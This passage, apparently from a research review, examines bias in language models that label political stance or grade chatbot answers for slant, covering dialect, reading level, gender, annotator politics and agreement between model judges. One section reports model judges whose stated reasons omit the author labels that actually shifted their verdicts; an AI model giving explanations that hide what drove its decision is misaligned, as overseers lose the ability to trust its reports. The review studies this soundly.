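Several studies have found that language models tend to answer political questionnaires to the left of centre. Such models may therefore misread conservatives more often than liberals, and Alizadeh and colleagues found GPT-4o less accurate on conservatives.

In *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025) tested the idea on two collections of tweets and one of news articles. They sorted the human-labelled stances into 2,606 that leaned right, such as opposing Hillary Clinton, and 1,499 that leaned left, such as supporting the feminist movement. They used four prompts to compare how well GPT-3.5 and several open models identified the stances in each group.

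The models' accuracy on left-leaning and right-leaning stances differed significantly in all three collections. But the direction changed from one collection to another, while the models hardly differed from one another. Averaged over all collections and prompts, no model's gap between left and right exceeded 0.09 in F1. If the models' own politics caused the errors, the same side should lose everywhere, and models with different politics should make different errors. The results point to the texts and their labels as the main cause. (The article's text and its table disagree about which side came out ahead in the two tweet collections, so the direction in each is uncertain.)

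The way Ng and colleagues sorted the stances also makes the test hard to interpret. In one of the tweet collections, every right-leaning stance opposes its target and every left-leaning one supports it. A model with no political preference would seem to favour the left there if it answered "for" too often, or the right if it tended to read angry tweets as opposition.

Asking the models to consider a text's political bias before judging its stance did not help. On the news articles, the average F1 was 0.34 with this prompt, compared with 0.49 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

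It is also unclear how to measure a model's lean. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families described themselves as centrist but gave left-libertarian answers when they had to respond to political propositions one at a time. Neither result shows how these models would classify someone else's opinion.

### The politics of human annotators

Measuring these errors requires correct labels, and the people who supply them have their own political views. The 2018 experiment found that party names influence human coders. A review by Webb Williams and colleagues, cited by Vallejo Vera and Driggers, reports that annotators' partisanship and gender can affect their labels, though a gender effect among American annotators did not appear among Dutch ones.

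The most direct test is *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 2,000 people each in the Netherlands and the United States. Each person read short statements on four issues and decided whether the speaker was in favour, was against or took no stance. Some participants saw explicit statements, for example that immigration should be made more difficult, while others saw vague ones, for example that many immigrants are crossing the border. The speaker was either a named party or "X".

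On explicit statements, nearly everyone gave the answer the researchers considered correct, and the distance between a person's own politics and the party's made almost no difference. On vague statements, the correct answer under a strict definition was "no stance", but people inferred a stance 85% of the time when they saw the party's name and 80% of the time when they saw "X". Hiding the name also made people 15 points more likely to judge a vague statement correctly.

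The abstract concludes that annotators' ideology can interfere with their judgment, a stronger claim than the results support. Annotators' distance from the party had small effects on how they judged the vague statements, about 10 points in the Netherlands and 5 in the United States. The two effects ran in opposite directions, and each appeared under only one of two definitions of a correct answer. Further checks with other measures of ideology found no bias. People who knew more about politics were more often correct in the Netherlands but less often correct in the United States.

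These results suggest that annotators' politics have little effect on their labels when a text states its position, but may have some effect when it does not. Van der Velden and colleagues think vague sentences are the norm in political text, and ordinary people's posts are often vaguer still. Annotators are also unrepresentative of the public, since small university teams write many of the labels and online workers tend to be younger and more liberal than average. If most annotators share an assumption about what a vague remark means, a high alpha will not reveal it.

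## Dialect, reading level and names

Spelling, grammar and sentence length differ between groups of people, and researchers cannot remove these differences from a text as easily as they can remove a party name. A model that associates a writing style with a political position may misjudge people who write in that style but hold a different position. It would then make more errors about some groups than others, even if its overall accuracy looked acceptable.

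### Equal opportunity difference

The equal opportunity difference compares a model's recall for two groups of writers. For the stance "against", it is:

equal opportunity difference = P(model answers "against" | writer is against, group A) − P(model answers "against" | writer is against, group B)

It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the model recognises opponents equally often in both groups. The same formula works for "in favour".

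Suppose a model judges posts about a new law by 100 supporters and 100 opponents from each of two groups (the figures are invented):

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters recognised (of 100) | 85 | 65 | +0.20 |
| Opponents recognised (of 100) | 65 | 85 | −0.20 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 0 |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, but it labels 120 people in group A as supporters (85 correctly and 35 wrongly) and 80 in group B. Its answers therefore put support for the law at 60% in group A and 40% in group B, when the true figure is 50% in each.

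Like any score based on human labels, the measure misses errors that the annotators and the model share.

### Reading level

Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, calculated this difference for five models: GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and FLAN-T5-large. They used three collections of posts that people had labeled for stance. PStance contains 20,914 tweets about Trump, Biden and Bernie Sanders. SCD contains 4,901 posts from a debating website about abortion, gay rights, marijuana and Barack Obama. KE-MLM contains tweets about Trump and Biden.

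None of the collections records who the writers were, so the researchers used software to label the texts by reading level and dialect. For reading level they used a standard formula:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Text that scores 80 or more is rated easy, 60 to 80 medium, 30 to 60 difficult, and anything lower very difficult. The formula is unreliable for short texts. "Weed should be legal because the ban has failed" has 9 words and 11 syllables and scores 94, while "Marijuana should be legal because prohibition has failed" has 8 words and 16 syllables and scores just under 30. These two invented sentences make the same point, but the formula rates the first as easy and the second as very difficult. This problem matters less for debate posts, which are longer than tweets.

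Dubreuil and colleagues then drew 1,000 samples in which every reading level had the same number of texts, with equal numbers for and against, and averaged the results. The clearest pattern was on marijuana, where most of the models were less likely to recognise opposition in easy texts than in difficult ones. The gap reached −0.4 for Mistral, as it would if a model recognised 40% of opponents who wrote simply and 80% of those who wrote in a complicated style. The models tended to associate simple writing with support for legal marijuana.

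The −0.4 gap probably comes from very few posts. Only 626 posts are about marijuana, and 29% of those oppose it. If easy posts are as common on this subject as in the whole collection, only about 20 of the opposing posts are easy. Drawing 1,000 samples does not make up for this, because the samples reuse the same posts. The gap is also the largest of about 240 (five models, six targets, four reading levels and two stances), so the true gap is probably smaller. Several models erred in the same direction, but they were all given the same posts, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

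The other patterns don't fit a single political stereotype. Mistral, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3.5 tended to classify difficult texts as supporting Obama, and all five models were less likely to detect opposition to Biden in very difficult texts. But GPT-3.5 and Llama tended to classify difficult texts as opposing gay rights, which they would not do if they simply treated educated writing as liberal. The gaps on abortion were close to zero.

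Differences between the posts other than reading level may explain part of these results. Someone who writes a long, careful post against marijuana may use different arguments from someone who writes a short one, and may state the position more clearly. Rewriting the same post in simpler language and checking whether the model's answer changes would isolate the effect of reading level, but Dubreuil and colleagues used the posts as they were.

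The table shows the average size of the gaps, ignoring direction, and each model's F1 on two of the collections. The F1 is weighted by class size and excludes texts on which the model gave no clear stance.

| Model | Average gap, reading level | Average gap, dialect | F1, debate posts | F1, PStance tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
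| FLAN-T5-large | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Falcon has the largest gaps for reading level, but its F1 is about what guessing would achieve, so it is unsuitable for this task regardless. Llama's small gaps are less reassuring than they look because the prompt allowed only "favor" or "against", and Llama gave some other answer for 61% of the PStance tweets and 37% of the debate posts.

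### African American English in tweets

Many but not all Black Americans speak African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. To find tweets written in it, Dubreuil and colleagues used a program that estimates the probability that a text belongs to each of four varieties of English, and assigned each tweet to the most probable one. They compared the African American English tweets with tweets in standard American English.

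The paper's abstract gives the association of African American dialect with opposition to Trump as one of two main examples of stereotypes in language models, but its results section reports "very little bias" from dialect. The Trump effect comes from one model, FLAN-T5, which was somewhat more likely to recognise opposition to Trump in African American English and opposition to Biden in standard English. The paper describes both effects as small.

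The results section is the better guide, and even the small gaps it reports may be partly chance. The program labelled only 339 of the 20,914 tweets as African American English. If these divide evenly among three politicians and two stances, there are about 57 for each combination. With so few tweets, a model that recognised 80% of stances and had no dialect bias would still show an average gap of about 0.04, the same as GPT-3.5's. The other four models had gaps of 0.07 to 0.09, so some of them may have a real but modest bias.

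The labels may also hide a larger effect. One tweet the researchers give as an example of African American English stands out mainly for its run-on clauses and spellings such as "wat" and "u", which people of all backgrounds use online. If the program often mistakes informal writing for dialect, the two groups of tweets differ less in dialect than their labels indicate, and any gap between them will look smaller than it is. The study is therefore weak evidence both for and against dialect bias.

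### The same text in two dialects

Writing the same text in both dialects avoids these problems. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) used this method to test 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models made more than 4 million judgments across two experiments.

For the dialect experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 angry or frustrated messages in standard English. He made a second version of each by applying up to nine documented features of African American English, such as leaving out "is" or using "ain't". The models read the texts without any mention of race or dialect and answered yes-or-no questions, for example whether the person was intelligent or whether the tone was professional.

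The names experiment used 211 short introductions that differed only in the person's first name. Törnberg chose 40 names for each of five groups (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) and asked 39 questions about each person. The table shows the change in the share of "yes" answers for each experiment, averaged over the 19 models.

| Question | African American English instead of standard English | Black name instead of white name |
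|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −0.774 | −0.009 |
| Is this an educated speaker? | −0.688 | −0.020 |
| Is the person hireable? | −0.305 | +0.031 |
| Is the person self-disciplined? | −0.148 | −0.060 |

All 19 models rated the African American English versions of the messages as less professional and less educated than the standard versions. Llama 4 Maverick called the tone professional in 94% of the standard versions and in none of the African American English ones. All 19 models were also more likely to find anger in the African American English versions (+0.153), and 18 were more likely to call them toxic (+0.091).

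Names had much smaller effects. After correction for the number of tests, 116 of 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant. In the largest average effect, models rated people with Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, by 0.076. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models not to discriminate by name in hiring, because outsiders can easily test for it, and that the models now overcorrect. Dialect is harder to audit, which may be why the dialect gaps remain.

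The dialect gap of 0.774 in the models' answers may reflect a smaller change in their estimates, because the prompt told them to answer "yes" if a statement was more likely than not to be true. A model whose confidence fell from 55% to 45% would switch from "yes" to "no". The texts also contain more dialect features per sentence than many real posts do. American office conventions favour standard English, which could explain the ratings for "professional tone" but not why 16 of the 19 models also rated the same people as less intelligent.

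The models were much less likely to infer facts about a person's life from dialect. African American English lowered the share of "yes" answers by only 0.061 when the question was whether the speaker had been to university, compared with 0.688 when it was whether the speaker sounded educated. Most of the introductions give no sign of university education, so many models may have answered "no" for both versions, leaving little room for a gap.

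### What this implies for political stance

Törnberg did not measure political stance, and none of his texts takes a political position, so the gaps he found cannot be assumed to be the same size for political stance. Standard English sounds professional almost by definition, whereas supporting a tax cut has nothing to do with grammar.

Models detect dialect and let it affect judgments that should depend on content, so dialect could affect a stance label in two ways. A model might associate African American English with Black voters, most of whom vote Democratic, and label an ambiguous post anti-Trump or pro-Biden. Or it might overestimate how angry the post is. Li and colleagues showed that models tend to treat negative texts as opposition, so a model that mistook dialect for anger would label the dialect's speakers "against" too often, whatever the target.

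If the model relies on party, it should find less opposition to Biden in African American English, but if it relies on perceived anger, it should find more. FLAN-T5 found less opposition to Biden and more to Trump, which fits the party explanation, though the effects were small and appeared in only one model.

Either effect should be strongest in vague posts, as with the effects of party names and annotators' own politics. When a post says "I'm voting for Biden", a stereotype about the writer adds little information.

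For a direct test, researchers could take political posts like those Dubreuil and colleagues used, have speakers of both dialects write each one in both, as Törnberg did with his introductions, and count how often the stance label changed. They would not need to know the true stance to see whether dialect affected the label.

### Different cues for the same group

Testing only one sign of a person's identity can give the wrong answer about bias. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The prompts asked for advice on health, salaries and the law, where the right answer did not depend on race or gender. The researchers indicated the user's race by first name, dialect, a previous conversation with a person of that race, or an explicit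 statement. They indicated gender in the same ways, except by dialect.

Cues of the same kind shifted the answers, relative to those given without any cue, in almost the same way for Black and white users (a correlation of about 0.98). Cues of different kinds had much less similar effects, even for users of the same race (about 0.66). The kind of cue therefore mattered more than the race it indicated.

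In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, one cue showed an advantage for Black users and another showed a disadvantage. Judged against the direction that most cues agreed on, a test with a single cue would have been wrong in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Dialect disagreed with the majority most often, in six of the nine combinations.

Putting a question into African American English lowered its reading level, and reading level predicted the models' answers in all nine combinations. Dubreuil and colleagues studied dialect and reading level separately, but the two are hard to separate in real writing. A stance gap between dialects may therefore be partly due to reading level.

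A model can also respond to dialect without connecting it to race. When asked to infer the user's race from questions in African American English, Llama answered "Black" 14.5% of the time and GPT-5.2 9.7%. OLMo 2 never did, yet dialect changed its advice the most of the three. Asking a model whether it has noticed a writer's race is therefore a poor test of whether dialect affects its judgments.

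Studies of hiring show the same problem with gender. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each with male and female versions that had the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 2.8%. But the versions also differed in their adjectives, with men described as "decisive", for example, and women as "empathetic". Where the researchers could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the adjectives accounted for the rest. Differences by race were less consistent.

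Some gaps between groups are only random variation. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) had 17 models assess patients whose race and sex were stated or suggested by a name. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. They point out that a model often changes its answer when given the same prompt again, so a gap means little until it is compared with this variation. They did not test dialect, the cue with the largest effects in Törnberg's study.

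### Gender and political group

Evidence on gender in stance detection is limited. A 2024 study by Yingjie Li and Yue Zhang found gender bias in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but tested them on sentences made from templates. Alizadeh and colleagues had two models infer the politics of surveyed Twitter users. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate for men than for women, but the difference was not significant.

Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of gender using speeches from the European Parliament. Five models read 1,548 speeches, half by members who had voted for the motion and half by members who had voted against, and predicted each speaker's vote. The researchers added a line to the prompt telling the model it was a male or a female member, and compared the results when every speaker had the same label.

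| Model | No gender given | All labelled male | All labelled female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.1% | 67.6% | 63.3% |
| Mistral Large | 75.4% | 77.8% | 70.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80.6% | 81.4% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.1% | 82.3% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 83.7% | 83.7% |

Mistral was 7 points less accurate when told the speaker was a woman, although the speeches were the same. GPT-4o's accuracy did not change.

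The study's other runs give an estimate of how much of this is random. One run labeled speakers with their true gender and another with the opposite one, so together they contain every speech once with each label. The all-male and all-female runs do too. If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, the accuracies in each pair would add up to the same total. For Claude the totals differ by 4.4 points, more than its 3.1-point gap between male and female labels, so that gap may be noise. For Mistral they differ by only 2 points, so its 7-point gap is probably real.

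These gaps come from stating the speaker's gender outright. From the speech alone, the models guessed the speaker's gender correctly 60% to 65% of the time, only slightly better than the 59% they would have scored by always answering "male". Llama labeled 71% of the women as men. Gender may be easier to detect in ordinary people's writing, and social media profiles often state it.

Accuracy differed more by political group. Without being told the group, GPT-4o predicted 88% of votes correctly for both the Socialists and the liberal Renew group, but 75% for the far-left group and 66% for the Greens. It got 86% right for the far-right Identity and Democracy group, so Yang and colleagues' conclusion that models do worse on both the far left and the far right holds for GPT-4o only on the left. The researchers' analysis of its mistakes points to a possible reason. When a speech mentioned climate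 policy or human rights, the model tended to predict a vote in favour, even if the speaker was criticising that particular proposal. Green members may often support a goal but vote against a law they consider too weak. A private citizen who wants stronger action than a bill offers could be misread in the same way.

### Other languages and non-native writers

Most of the evidence on stance comes from English, and researchers who study other languages sometimes translate the texts first, which can lose information about stance. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the parliamentary speeches in their original languages and in three machine translations. It was right 84.2% of the time with the originals and between 75.8% and 78.1% with the translations, even though it had produced one of the translations itself.

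The result was the opposite for Luxembourgish, which has far fewer speakers than most of the EU's official languages. *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026) tested models on a related task, labelling the attitudes to languages that people expressed in comments on Luxembourgish news. GPT-5 was the best model in every language, and the best overall results came from English translations, which people had corrected by hand, including mistakes caused by irregular spelling. Careful translation may therefore help when a model handles a language poorly, but unchecked translation can worsen results when the model already handles the original well.

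Non-native writers may face a similar problem to dialect speakers. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six models rated Japanese writing by non-native speakers lower on competence and warmth, without being told who had written it. They marked it down most for fluency, and the pattern of their ratings largely matched that of human readers. The study did not cover politics. But people writing in a second language often use shorter sentences and simpler words, so a model that treats simple English as a sign of support for legal marijuana could misjudge them too.

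Many of these writers now use AI to draft or revise their text, so fewer will submit unedited writing in future. Using AI could remove the grammatical errors that lower their ratings, but it would also raise the reading level, and reading level affected the stance labels in Dubreuil and colleagues' tests.

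## Language models as judges of political slant

Companies that build chatbots want to know whether their chatbots' answers favour one political side. A test can produce thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so developers often have another language model grade them, a practice known as LLM-as-judge. This resembles labelling a manifesto sentence or a tweet, but the judge grades how a text treats a political question rather than its author's beliefs. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of this kind in autumn 2025.

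### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. In the neutral question on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the user calls immigration an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use its military.

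GPT-5 thinking, which reasons before it answers, graded the responses. Its instructions list five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user did not ask for it, and refusing to discuss politics without a good reason. For each fault, the grader lists the problems it finds and gives a score. It then gives a final score between 0 and 1, where 1 is very biased.

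Among the older models, o3 had the highest bias score at 0.138, followed by GPT-4o at 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions drew more biased responses than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations are not about politics, so the rate among political responses would be higher. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

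OpenAI refined the grader's instructions using reference answers it wrote to illustrate its standard of objectivity. Even these answers did not score zero. The grader was itself an OpenAI model, and it graded some of its own responses. OpenAI gives no figure for how often the grader agrees with human readers or with another company's model.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests that ask for the same help with opposing political positions. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics, and the requests range from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the responses.

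According to Anthropic's technical description, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the judge measures even-handedness by reading both responses and choosing between (A) the first is better, (B) the second is better, and (C) they are similarly helpful. The instructions define "better" according to the task, for example by evidence and persuasiveness for arguments and by originality for stories. A pair counts as even-handed if the model assigns C a probability above 0.5. A pair with probabilities of 0.30 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.45 for C therefore fails, even though C is the most likely answer.

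The other two measures grade each response separately on a scale. For opposing perspectives, 1 is a confident one-sided argument and 5 is a response so heavily qualified that its position is hard to find. The test adds the probabilities of 4 and 5 and again applies a threshold of 0.5. It measures refusals in the same way.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 Maverick on 66%. These percentages do not show which side a model favoured in the remaining pairs. They also depend on what the judge counts as a good argument. A judge that overrates left-wing arguments may rate two essays as equal when the right-wing one is better.

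Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, still has a section on political bias and even-handedness. OpenAI does not seem to have published a successor to its 2025 test.

### How far the judges agreed

As a check, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 grade responses to 250 of the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on even-handedness in 94% of cases and with GPT-5 in 92%. In a similar exercise with human graders, agreement was 85%.

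The models' percentages are less impressive than they look because most pairs are even-handed, with the six models' scores averaging 89.5%. If the smaller sample resembled the full test, a judge that always answered "similarly helpful" would have agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on about nine pairs in ten. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement between two judges, was 0.76 with Opus 4.1 and 0.55 with GPT-5.

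Anthropic acknowledges the imbalance and recommends comparing the judges with people instead. But the 85% figure appears to be how often people agreed with one another, and Anthropic does not report how often Claude's verdicts matched people's. Two copies of the same model would agree almost every time, whether or not they were right.

Anthropic also compared the judges' overall scores for each tested model. The scores from Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 correlated at 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing perspectives and 0.82 for refusals. These correlations are based on only a handful of models, so a single outlier such as Llama 4 can account for much of each one. For opposing perspectives, Anthropic had also lowered Claude's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 because that best matched GPT-5's answers, which inflates the agreement.

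GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of responses even-handed when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Claude counted such pairs as uneven. The judges applied different standards despite having the same instructions, so Llama 4's 66% partly reflects Claude's strictness.

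Disagreement can be much worse. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), models from Cohere, Google and OpenAI graded the same 2,419 pairs with a similar method. The Google and OpenAI judges' refusal scores correlated at 0.73, but Cohere's correlated negatively with both, even though refusal should be one of the easier things to judge. Anyone using only the Cohere judge would have had a full set of scores and no sign that the other judges disagreed.

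Both developers' tests are also easier than judging a person. The judge knows what the user asked, and in Anthropic's test it also sees a matching response for the other side. A post on a neighbourhood forum has no such prompt or matching response. Random mistakes on single responses largely cancel out over 1,350 pairs, so a developer can still compare models, but a mistake isn't averaged out when a model infers someone's politics from one post.

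### Why agreement is weak evidence

Judges can agree because they make the same mistake, and *PoliticsBench* (2026) contains a small example. The researchers expected every judge to have a political lean, so they chose three that differed: Grok 4.1 (the furthest right of the models they had tried), GPT-4.1 mini (the furthest left) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (in between). The judges' agreement was almost perfect, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. They then scored three control texts, with positive numbers for left and negative ones for right. On average, the left-leaning text got 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5, which is left of centre.

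Averaging the scores of judges with different leans did not give the balanced text a score of zero. The text may really have leaned slightly left, and one text is limited evidence. But if the judges were wrong, their high agreement did not reveal the error, and a centrist writer scored by all three would be rated left of centre.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges share mistakes. They used pairs of chatbot answers for which a benchmark lists the better one, so they knew when a judge was wrong. They summarised the result as an effective number of judges:

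effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the judges' errors are independent, ten judges count as ten. For ten judges built from five small open models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21, so they counted as about 3.5 independent judges.

The errors of more accurate judges were more correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together are worth 1.4 independent judges. Two judges that each err on 8 pairs in 100 would both be wrong on fewer than 1 in 100 if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on nearly 5 in 100, so when one is wrong, there is a 60% chance that the other is too.

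On a second set of pairs, about the safety of answers, the same three judges averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Using different companies' models did not help much either, since errors on the first set correlated at 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among Google's own models.

Language models probably share errors because they learn from much of the same web text and go through similar training afterwards, though Hossain and colleagues did not establish the cause. Their pairs were not specifically political. Shared errors could be more common in politics, where several models lean the same way, but measuring them would require agreed right answers, which don't exist for political slant.

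When a second language model agrees with the first, that adds some confirmation, but much less than a second independent judgment would. This matters for any method that relies on agreement between models. Pagan and colleagues, for instance, assigned Twitter users' politics using a rule based on agreement between two small models.

Judges can also favor their own company's models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. Self-grading does not always inflate scores, though. In *Clash of Languages*, Gemini rated its own responses 0.45 percentage points less even-handed than the other judges did.

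### Judges compared with people

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) is one of the few papers to directly compare model and human ratings of political lean. Three model judges and three volunteers from the researchers' lab rated 100 chatbot responses on a scale from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). The models' average correlated with the people's average at 0.626, so it accounted for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. The researchers had picked the kind of response on which the model judges agreed least, so the correlation might be higher for clearer texts.

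People also find the task hard. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), human raters often gave the same response quite different bias scores. Their scores generally rose with the model judge's but covered a narrower range. A judge like this is more useful for comparing large groups of texts than for scoring a single text.

*Poli-Bias* used Claude Opus 4.5 to score pairs of responses about international conflicts on five kinds of bias, from 0 to 3. The study tested no Anthropic models, so the judge never scored a model from its own developer. GLM-4.7 rescored every pair, both judges rescored some with the countries' names hidden, and two people rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. The two judges ranked the tested models consistently and agreed reasonably well with the human raters. Hiding the names changed the scores little.

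Another way to measure slant is to ask the public. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in chatbots' answers on contentious topics. OpenAI's grader, by contrast, rated the company's models close to objective on most questions. Both results can be right, since the studies used different questions and measured different things. But a developer's score does not show whether readers will find the answers neutral.

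Researchers can compare a model's judgments of news articles with labels that people have already assigned. In *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 label articles as left, right, centre or uncertain. One collection had a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each of 1,022 events. GPT-3.5 called 60.5% of the left-leaning articles centrist, about 6 percentage points more than the share for right-leaning articles. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model leans left and so treats left-leaning writing as neutral. They had to assume that the human labels were correct and that the model's errors came from bias rather than a general inability to do the task.

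The pattern varied with the subject. On articles about Trump's administration, GPT-3.5 was more likely to call the right-leaning ones centrist. Mistral, an open model, showed the opposite tendency overall.

Lin and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 to make its answers unbiased. The gap between left and right shrank from 6 points to 1, but the share of slanted articles the model recognised fell from 15.4% to 6.7%. The gap shrank mainly because the model labelled even fewer articles as left or right. An instruction like this would make a model's labels for people look more balanced without making them more accurate.

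When GPT-3.5 continued political articles and then labelled its own continuations, it labelled about 70% of them centrist. Methods that compared the same continuations with human-labelled articles classified only about 15% as centrist. GPT-3.5 is an old model and the comparison methods were crude, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on a model alone to judge its own neutrality.

### Labels missing from the stated reasons

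*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prejudice in a language model's verdicts shows up in its explanations. Six models chose the better of two responses and gave a short reason. The researchers added an invented sentence about each response, such as that an educated author wrote the first and an uneducated author the second, then swapped the two sentences and asked again. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories.

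The shift is the difference in how often a judge picked the first response under each of two author labels. If a judge picked the first story 80 times out of 100 when its author was labelled "educated" and 15 times when its author was labelled "uneducated", the shift was 65 points. A judge that ignored the labels would have a shift of about zero. The table shows the shifts for three of the judges on stories. Positive numbers mean the judge favoured the label listed first.

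| Labels | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 70B | Reasons that mentioned the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educated or uneducated author | 8 | 65 | 46 | 1.5% to 5.5% |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | 16 | 71 | 14 | 0% |
| Old or young author | 8 | 29 | 15 | 0% |
| Human or language model | 16 | 25 | 11 | 0% |
| Male or female author | −2 | −6 | −2 | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choice of story depended mostly on the invented date, but its reasons never mentioned the date. With only 100 pairs, the small shifts for gender could be chance. Labelling the authors Black or white also had only small effects, with no consistent direction across the judges. A judge's reasons can also overstate a factor's influence. On the factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned the author's race in 46% of its reasons, though race hardly affected its choices.

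The missing labels do not prove concealment, since the prompt asked only for a brief explanation and the models may have left out much else. All six models are old, and none of the texts was political. Still, a model's explanation for labelling someone conservative is poor evidence that the label came from the person's views rather than their spelling or apparent education. A better test is to change the suspect feature and ask again, as Törnberg did with dialect. The weak effects of stated race and gender do not rule out a strong effect of dialect.

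### Errors in opposite directions

Different models can also be wrong in opposite ways on the same texts. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) compared three small open models, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on tweets that people had already labelled. Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. On hate speech, Mistral missed 5% of the hateful tweets but wrongly flagged 60% of the rest. A study that switched from Zephyr to Mistral midway would have found a false rise in hate speech.

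The models erred in the same direction on abortion. People had labelled 67.5% of the 280 tweets "against" abortion. The table shows the share that each model labelled "against" with each of four versions of the prompt.

| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Emphasis on safety and fairness | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Told to act as a labelling function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
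| Told to reason first | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

With plain instructions, Zephyr found at most 41% of the tweets by opponents (27.9 / 67.5), even if all its "against" labels were correct. The limit for the other two models was 65%. Extra "none" (neutral) labels accounted for much of the shortfall in "against" labels.

Kotte calls this neutrality bias and links it to training that steers models away from strong positions. Another possible explanation is that the models need clearer evidence than the human annotators did. The tweets come from the collection by Mohammad and colleagues, whose annotators could infer a stance from a text that did not name the target, while a model applying a stricter standard may answer "none" to a tweet about the value of life. Either way, opponents of abortion would be undercounted, and the study cannot show whether the same happens on other subjects or in larger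 models.

A correct total can also hide errors about individuals. The language model Zephyr labelled 43% of 500 tweets as hateful, which was exactly the true share. But it missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 others, so more than a quarter of its labels were wrong. The total was correct because these errors cancelled out, as errors could also have done in Cerina's election estimates.

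Kotte recommends labelling 50 to 100 examples by hand before a larger run, then counting each kind of error separately. This check would reveal errors as large as Zephyr's, but not a difference of a few points between groups of writers.

### Whose definition the model applies

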